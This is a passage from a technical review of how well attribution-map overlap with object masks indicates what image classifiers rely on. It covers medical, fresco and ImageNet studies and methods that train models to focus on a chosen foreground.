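Ejection fraction is the percentage of the blood in the heart's left ventricle that leaves in one beat. Cardiologists calculate it from the ventricle's volume when it is fullest and when it is emptiest. Because the calculation depends on a specific place and two specific moments, estimating ejection fraction is an unusually good task for testing overlap. *Anatomically Faithful but Temporally Diffuse* (Han and Kim, 2026) examined a transformer and a convolutional network that estimate ejection fraction from ultrasound videos. It used 1,276 test videos in which experts had outlined the ventricle.

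For each map, Han and Kim took the 30% of positions with the highest attribution and measured how much of the ventricle they covered. A random 30% of positions covers about 30% of a ventricle of any size, and random maps put through the same procedure covered 31%. The transformer's maps covered 1.49 times as much as random maps, and the convolutional network's covered 2.25 times as much. Using the ventricle's share of the image as the chance level had given ratios of 3.04 and 3.76, but that baseline suits attribution share and is wrong for a region of fixed size.

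Han and Kim's deletion test gives little support to their claim that this overlap makes both models "anatomically faithful". When they removed the transformer's tokens in order of attribution, its estimate of ejection fraction changed by an average of 5.50 percentage points, compared with 5.61 when they removed tokens in random order. If the model had depended mainly on the highlighted tokens, removing them first should have changed the estimate more. Han and Kim give this result little weight because a video with missing tokens is unlike the videos the model was trained on, whichever tokens are missing. That criticism is fair, but without the deletion test, the overlap shows only where the attribution falls.

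Han and Kim's test of timing is more informative. They replaced each short slice of the video in turn with the clip's mean. Replacing slices near the two defining moments had 1.05 times the average effect on the transformer and 1.15 times on the convolutional network. The transformer's map gave those slices 1.08 times the average attribution, which matches their slightly above-average effect on the model. Han and Kim suggest that the models can estimate ejection fraction from the whole clip because every frame shows the ventricle's shape. A foreground containing only the two defining moments would follow the medical definition but miss most of what the models use.

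They also tested the convolutional network on 1,182 videos of children without retraining it. The correlation between its estimates and the experts' values fell from 0.85 to 0.57, and its mean error was 7.2 points, worse than the 6.0 points from giving every child the same value. Its maps still covered 1.86 times as much of the ventricle as random maps, so a clinician could not have told from the overlap that the estimates had become unreliable.

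### Brain tumours

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, compared overlap with removal tests on brain scans. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour, once in the usual way and once with CGC, a method that trains the model so that its Grad-CAM maps move with the image when it is cropped or flipped. They did not use the radiologists' tumour masks in either training run. In the table, IROF is a removal test that deletes whole superpixels in order of attribution.

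| Measure | Usual training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribution share | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap scores rose, but of the three removal tests, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between groups of patients, so they don't show that the maps became either more or less faithful.

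The results for pituitary tumours are harder to explain. With the usual training, the network classified 94.9% of these scans correctly, but the tumour's attribution share was only 3.2%. The deletion score was 0.07 and IROF was 0.91, both far better than for the other two types. Removing the highlighted regions quickly stopped the network from giving the correct answer, even though those regions rarely included the tumour. The network may recognise these scans by the surrounding anatomy. Earlier research showed that models can predict tumour type in this data set from non-tumour information, including which slice of the brain the scan shows.

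However, the insertion score for pituitary tumours was the worst of the three, at 0.43. The network may stop predicting "pituitary" when a large part of any scan is missing, in which case the deletion score would be good for almost any map. Removing parts of the scan in random order would help to test this. The map is also coarse, with 12 by 12 cells for a scan of 384 by 384 pixels, so attribution for a small tumour would spill over its edges. Akter and colleagues rightly decline to conclude that the network used non-tumour features.

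### Noise on the object or its surroundings

In 2022 Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, measured reliance on the foreground without using an attribution map. Their data set, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with hand-drawn masks of the objects and of 18 attributes such as wheels and floppy ears. They added random noise either to the object or to everything else and recorded how often each model still gave the right answer. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the foreground, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ the mean of the two, relative foreground sensitivity is

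$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that mean accuracy, which allows a fair comparison between models that differ in how well they tolerate noise. A model with an accuracy of 0.90 under background noise and 0.60 under foreground noise has an RFS of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A more robust model with accuracies of 0.98 and 0.92 has a gap of only 0.06, but its RFS is also 0.6. A negative RFS means that background noise reduces accuracy more than foreground noise does.

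Moayeri and colleagues used seven noise levels and ten repetitions, for about 350,000 trials per model. All the models were more than 90% accurate on clean images, but their relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) differed widely. ResNets trained adversarially, on images altered to fool them, had the lowest RFS. Transformers became relatively more sensitive to the foreground as the noise increased.

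Grad-CAM maps did not reveal these differences between models. Moayeri and colleagues kept the pixels above half of each map's maximum and computed their IoU with the object. The average IoU was similar across models. It varied much more between classes, as did sensitivity to the foreground. IoU would therefore have been little help in choosing the model least dependent on backgrounds, but it could have helped researchers decide which classes to examine.

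Part of the disagreement may come from the IoU, which depends on the threshold and is higher for maps that fill the whole object. Adding noise to the background could also disrupt how a network processes the object beside it, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the network was using the background as evidence. A larger region receives more noise in total, but Moayeri and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the test with the total held equal.

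### Fresco fragments

In an image of a broken wall painting, the fragment's edge marks exactly where the evidence ends and the filler begins. Miketek, Barchielli and colleagues (2026), in *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification*, trained transformers to recognise the style of a fragment placed on a square canvas. One version receives the fragment on an empty background. A masked version blocks every patch that contains only background. A third receives a square picture in which an inpainting model has extended the painting beyond the fragment's edges.

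For 100 fragments, they computed maps with ShapBPT and divided the positive attribution among the fragment's interior, its boundary and the background:

| Version | Interior | Boundary | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.561 | 0.343 | 0.096 |
| Masked | 0.570 | 0.324 | 0.106 |
| Inpainted | 0.513 | 0.204 | 0.284 |

The masked version gives an idea of the map's error. It can't use patches that contain only background, yet a tenth of its attribution falls on them or on background pixels in patches that cross the fragment's edge. The ordinary version's background share of 0.096 is therefore poor evidence that it uses the empty canvas. The inpainted version's share is much higher, at 0.284, and Miketek and colleagues warn that the model takes part of its evidence from paint that the inpainting model invented. Some of that evidence may still reflect the real fragment, because the inpainting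 model continues its colours and patterns.

Overlap is hard to interpret at the fragment's boundary because attribution there could reflect either the paint near the edge or the fragment's shape. A third of the ordinary version's attribution lies there. Miketek and colleagues found that blurring the paint, shuffling its pixels or replacing it with its mean colour harmed the predictions most. Keeping only the silhouette also caused a large drop. These tests show that the models need the paint, but they don't rule out that the models also use shape. Testing for use of shape would require keeping the paint and changing the outline.

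### Overlap and human decisions

Some researchers care less about faithfulness than about whether a map helps people work with a model. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay participants. Each participant saw a photograph, the classifier's answer and its confidence, and decided whether the answer was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

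One group saw heatmaps from a salient-object detector, a model that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. On ImageNet photographs, including some altered to fool the classifier, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for people shown Grad-CAM, 73.9% for those shown extremal perturbations and 72.4% for those shown no heatmap. The differences among the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant. People shown similar training images did best, at 76.1%. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the classifier is right or wrong, so they give users little help in spotting mistakes.

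They then correlated participants' accuracy with the maps' scores on the pointing game, IoU and localisation (the test that draws a box from the map). For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for extremal perturbations on both sets, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

This is good evidence that a high overlap score doesn't guarantee a useful map, but the correlations probably understate the relationship between overlap and usefulness. As few as two people judged some image-map pairs, and averages over so few people are noisy, which pulls a correlation towards zero. Nguyen and colleagues also used only images that the classifier had got right, so the correct response was always to accept its answer. The correlations therefore can't show whether overlap helps people catch errors, which is the more important use.

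### Where overlap scores are useful

Overlap scores work well as a screen for shortcuts. Moayeri and colleagues subtracted the average attribution of the background from that of the object and looked at the images with the lowest results. These included ships whose maps highlighted water and coasts, and birds whose maps highlighted branches and feeders. Ships and birds also had low sensitivity to the foreground in the noise test. A screen only has to find images worth checking, so wrongly flagging an image just wastes some time. Missing an image is more serious, because a method that always highlights the object would hide every shortcut.

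The same caution applies to the error labels in Cluster-based Concept Importance, because the label "background-driven" is accurate only if the map correctly locates the evidence the model used.

Overlap is stronger evidence when the researcher has built the image and knows which regions contain no information. In CLEVR-XAI, attribution on the plain grey surface is hard to justify. In the fresco study, patches outside the fragment can't influence the masked model, so attribution there must be an error. Attribution on the correct object is weaker evidence, because a trained network may have several ways to reach the answer even in an artificial scene.

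Sagemüller and Verdier defend the pointing game on other grounds. They argue that if existing methods often point to the object, the classifier probably does rely substantially on objects, so a new method should score about as well. This argument is reasonable when the existing methods work in different ways, but weaker if they all favour prominent objects. Sagemüller and Verdier also say that the cases in which a map points outside the box may be the most instructive. Their own method scored 84.3% on 1,000 images where Grad-CAM scored 90.5%. They suggest that the extra misses could reflect greater sensitivity to odd behaviour in the classifier, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether that is the reason or the method is simply worse.

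Researchers can also use overlap to check maps they have optimised for another test. Schinagl and colleagues compared AHA's maps with ImageNet object masks, which were not used to train it for deletion and insertion. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of models for wildlife monitoring, measures both how much of the strong attribution falls inside the animal's box and how often altering the image lowers the model's confidence below the detection threshold.

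## Training a model to rely on a chosen foreground

An annotated mask costs more than a box, which costs more than an automatic mask. A researcher can test fairly directly whether the extra precision is worth the money by training the same model to rely on different foregrounds and comparing the resulting models on new images.

### The extra loss term

The usual method adds a second term to the loss that training minimises:

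$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{loc}}$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{class}}$ measures classification errors, $\mathcal L_{\text{loc}}$ is high when the attribution falls in the wrong place, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. At each step, the training program computes an attribution map, compares it with the foreground, and adjusts the model's weights to improve both the classification and the map. The attribution method must be differentiable. Integrated Gradients is differentiable but slow, because each map requires several gradient computations.

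*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compares four versions of $\mathcal L_{\text{loc}}$. One of them, the Energy loss, is new and is the negative of the attribution share. In the table, $M_p$ is 1 inside the foreground $F$ and 0 outside, and $\hat R_p$ is the attribution, scaled so that its largest value is 1. The last three columns show each loss for three attribution maps of an invented 20-pixel image. The foreground is a 10-pixel box, and the object fills 6 of those pixels. One map is 1 on the object, one on the whole box and one on the whole image, and each is 0 elsewhere.

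| Loss | Formula | Object | Box | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $\frac1N\sum_p\lvert M_p-\hat R_p\rvert$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy | $-\frac{1}{\lvert F\rvert}\sum_{p\in F}\log\hat R_p$ | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| RRR* | $\sum_{p\notin F}\hat R_p^2$ | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Energy | $-\text{share}$ | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The L1 and cross-entropy losses are lower for the map that fills the box than for the one that follows the object, so they encourage the model to use the background in the corners of the box. Cross-entropy also ignores everything outside the box. The RRR* and Energy losses are the same for both maps, so the model can use whatever inside the box is most informative. Unlike RRR*, the Energy loss also directly rewards attribution inside the box. But it counts only positive attribution, so a model can treat water as evidence against "bicycle" without increasing the loss.

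Rao and colleagues trained with boxes instead of masks. They report that with the Energy loss, models concentrate on the object even though the boxes include background, and that guidance still works when the boxes are too coarse or when only 1% of the training images have them. They also used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite pictures. In the training pictures, land birds always appear on land and water birds on water. In the test pictures, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. Using a small number of boxes in training improved accuracy on the test pictures.

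Training with a bounding box can't discourage a model from using a shortcut that lies inside the box. One of their examples is a model that treats a person as evidence for "bicycle". A box round a ridden bicycle contains much of the rider, so the Energy loss doesn't penalise attribution to that part of the rider. A mask of the bicycle would exclude the rider.

### Annotated and unsupervised masks

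In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) compared expensive masks from the human annotators of ImageNet-S with cheap ones from TokenCut, which finds objects without labels. They used the masks to fine-tune seven vision transformers, which means training them a little further, on only 1,500 ImageNet images, three from each of 500 classes.

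Their attribution map resembles attention rollout, but it multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score and drops negative products, so it depends on the class. With $R$ for this map, $S$ for the mask and $\bar S$ for its complement, the loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal L=0.8\big[2\,\mathrm{MSE}(R\odot\bar S,0)+0.3\,\mathrm{MSE}(R\odot S,1)\big]+0.2\,\mathcal L_{\text{class}}$$

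MSE is the mean squared error. The first term penalises attribution on the background. The second rewards attribution on the object and has a much smaller weight, partly because it pushes every object pixel towards a value of 1, although the model may need only some of them. The third keeps the model close to its original predictions by raising its confidence in the class it already predicts.

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over the seven models.

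| Test images | Annotated masks | TokenCut masks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new images of the same kind) | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead classifiers) | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet (varied backgrounds and viewpoints) | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R (art, sculpture and other renditions) | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | +1.1 |

The annotated masks had no advantage over TokenCut's. The two columns never differ by more than 0.3 points, while repeating the fine-tuning with other random sets of 500 classes changed the ImageNet-A results by up to 0.8 points (one standard deviation). On synthetic images that vary the object's position or rotation, the average gains were 3.6 points for position and 5.2 for rotation with annotated masks, and 3.8 and 5.4 with TokenCut's.

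The training method mattered far more than the source of the masks. On ImageNet-A, the base-size transformer started at 16.0% and reached 24.1% with annotated masks and 23.0% with masks from TokenCut. Two earlier methods, which penalise gradients on the background, reached only 17.5% and 18.9% with the same annotated masks. The comparison may be a little unfair to these earlier methods, which Chefer and colleagues found hard to tune.

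Not every class needed masks. On ImageNet-A, the base-size transformer improved by 8.1 points both on the 500 classes in the fine-tuning set and on the classes outside it.

Exact masks probably made no difference because most of the benefit came from the background term. The base-size transformer reached 24.1% on ImageNet-A with or without the foreground term, but only 19.1% without the background term. A slightly oversized mask still leaves most of the background outside it, so the background term changes little. A mask that misses half the object is more harmful, because the background term then penalises attribution on the missing half.

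The result doesn't extend to every automatically generated mask. ImageNet photographs often show one large object near the centre, which suits TokenCut, so its masks may have been close to the annotators'. Scenes with many objects, such as a crowded street, would be a harder test.

### Moving the foreground to another background

Nauen and colleagues change the training images instead of the loss. Their method, ForAug, cuts objects out of images using masks from Grounded SAM and pastes them onto other backgrounds at random positions and sizes. An inpainting model fills the hole each object leaves, so the filled-in image can serve as a background for objects of any class.

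The masks are automatic, so ForAug needs a way to reject bad ones. It prompts Grounded SAM with the class name and a broader category, such as "sorrel" and "horse", and repeats this with still broader categories to get up to three masks. Six trained classifiers then help choose among them. If $P_{fg}$ is their average probability for the correct class on the cut-out object, $P_{bg}$ the same on the filled-in background, and $a$ the object's area as a fraction of the background picture, the score is

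$$\log P_{fg}+\log(1-P_{bg})+2\log\big(1-|a-0.1|\big)$$

A good mask therefore contains the evidence for the class and leaves none in the background. Suppose a mask of a whole dog has $P_{fg}=0.9$ and $P_{bg}=0.05$, and a mask of its head has $P_{fg}=0.85$ and $P_{bg}=0.5$, because the body is still in the background. The first two terms sum to −0.16 for the whole dog and −0.86 for the head, so they favour the whole dog. But if the dog fills half the picture and the head 15%, the last term brings the totals to −1.18 for the whole dog and −0.96 for the head, so the head scores higher. Nauen and colleagues set the constants using a hand-annotated sample, so such reversals are presumably uncommon.

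A mask that is too small would be a worse mistake than one that is too large. Nauen and colleagues shrank or enlarged the masks for TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and trained only on the recombined images. Accuracy stayed stable with enlarged masks but dropped quickly with shrunken ones. Evidently, cutting off parts of an object does more harm than including some of its original background. The edge itself hardly matters, since blurring it raised accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.1 points.

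Much of the benefit came from the new backgrounds. A small transformer trained on TinyImageNet reached 69.9% accuracy with each object on its own filled-in background, 75.5% with backgrounds from the same class, and 77.5% with backgrounds from any class.

Nauen and colleagues also tested reliance on the background with Corner-Cases, a set of images made by cutting objects out along their annotated boxes and pasting them onto the original or a random background. The table shows accuracy for centred objects 112 pixels wide.

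| Model | Training | Original background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Usual | 64.7% | 46.3% | 18.4 |
| ViT-B | ForAug | 75.7% | 65.7% | 10.0 |
| DeiT-S | Usual | 73.3% | 58.8% | 14.5 |
| DeiT-S | ForAug | 73.2% | 62.3% | 10.9 |
| Swin-Ti | Usual | 71.7% | 58.2% | 13.5 |
| Swin-Ti | ForAug | 76.0% | 65.7% | 10.3 |

The gap narrowed for all three models. DeiT-S is the most interesting because its ordinary ImageNet accuracy didn't improve (80.1% before ForAug, 80.0% after), yet it became less sensitive to the background. The test images are pasted together much like the training images, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with pasted objects. Familiarity can't explain ViT-B's 16-point gain on the natural photographs of ImageNet-A, though the varied object sizes and positions may have contributed to that gain as well as the backgrounds.

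### Scoring each mask before using it

*FVG-PT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far to trust each automatic mask. It starts from a version of CLIP adapted by prompt tuning, which learns a few extra input vectors and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. The segmentation model SEEM creates a foreground mask from a simple prompt such as "The flower in the middle". A small network, the reliability gate, then gives each mask a trust score $r$ between 0 and 1.

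The gate learns from the labelled training images. Its target is 1 if the adapted model has a lower classification loss on the cut-out foreground than on the whole image, and 0 otherwise. It estimates this from three numbers: how much more certain the model is on the cut-out, how similar its two sets of class probabilities are, and how much of the image the mask covers. Li and colleagues then train a small add-on whose class probabilities $p$ should match those for the foreground or the whole image, depending on $r$:

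$$\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}=r\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{fg}\,\|\,p)+(1-r)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{full}\,\|\,p)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The table gives average accuracy over 11 data sets for CoOp, one of the four prompt-tuning methods tested.

| Version | Classes used in training | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp alone | 80.9% | 70.0% |
| Foreground guidance without the gate | 81.0% | 63.1% |
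| Foreground guidance with the gate | 82.4% | 63.5% |
| Gate and calibration | 82.4% | 73.6% |

Guidance from unchecked masks added 0.1 points on the training classes, while guidance with the gate added 1.5. Both versions lost about 7 points on new classes. The last version avoids this loss by leaving out the foreground add-on for new classes and mixing in the scores of the original CLIP, a step that Li and colleagues call calibration. The improvement on new classes therefore does not come from the foreground.

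The gate measures whether a mask helps the classifier, not whether the mask is accurate. A perfect outline of a boat gets a target of 0 if the model recognises boats better with the water in view. Some of the gain may have little to do with objects. Accuracy on the training classes rose by 2.9 points on texture photographs, where the foreground is hard to define, and fell by 1.2 points on photographs of pets. Training the add-on with $r$ fixed at 0, so that it never uses a mask, would help separate the effect of the foreground from that of the extra training.

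### Training on the yardstick

If a researcher trains a model to have a high attribution share, the share is no longer good evidence that the model relies on the object. The model may now depend less on the background, or it may have changed so that the attribution method misses a dependence that is still there. Sundararajan and colleagues' one-input model shows how the second can happen, because it has a flat stretch where the gradient is zero although the input matters. If a network's response to water had levelled off in the same way, a loss on gradients would not penalize the network, even if it needed the water to answer "boat".

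In Chefer and colleagues' results, the models whose maps improved more did not always gain more accuracy. After fine-tuning, the mean IoU between the maps and annotated masks rose for all seven models, as one would expect from the loss. Chefer and colleagues don't split these scores by the source of the training masks, so we can't tell which source gives the better overlap. The largest rise was 17.4 points, for the large version of a transformer called AugReg. The base-size ViT's score rose by only 7.5 points, yet it gained more accuracy on ObjectNet than the large AugReg model with either kind of mask.

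They also write that without the classification term, the maps come to resemble the masks while accuracy "plummets". In their figures, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 81.5% to 77.8% for the base-size ViT and did not fall at all for DeiT-B, a transformer of the same size. Still, the ViT result shows that training can improve a map while making the classifier less accurate.

The accuracy tests on new kinds of images are better evidence, because they don't involve a map. Chefer and colleagues found large gains on ObjectNet and small ones on sketches, which often have no background. We would expect this pattern if the models had become less dependent on backgrounds, but these test sets also differ from ImageNet in many other ways. Waterbirds-100 is a more specific test of this dependence, because the backgrounds in its test pictures are unrelated to the type of bird. A model that classifies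 birds by their background will therefore be wrong about half the time.

ForAug avoids the most direct form of circularity because its training never uses an attribution map. Foreground focus rose for ViT, DeiT and ResNet models whether Nauen and colleagues computed it with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ or Integrated Gradients. Swin transformers, however, had a focus below 1 with Grad-CAM, which on its own would suggest that they depend unusually heavily on the background. Nauen and colleagues suspect the low score is due to how Grad-CAM works with that design. The Corner-Cases results support this explanation, since a normally trained Swin-Ti lost less accuracy on random backgrounds than ViT-B did.

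The evidence from *FVG-PT* is more circular. Li and colleagues report that as accuracy rises from CLIP to CoOp to their own method, the class probabilities for the whole image move closer to those for the foreground. But their loss trains the add-on to match the foreground probabilities whenever the gate rates the mask as reliable. Moayeri and colleagues' test, which adds noise to the object or its surroundings, would be more informative because it uses neither an attribution map nor this loss.
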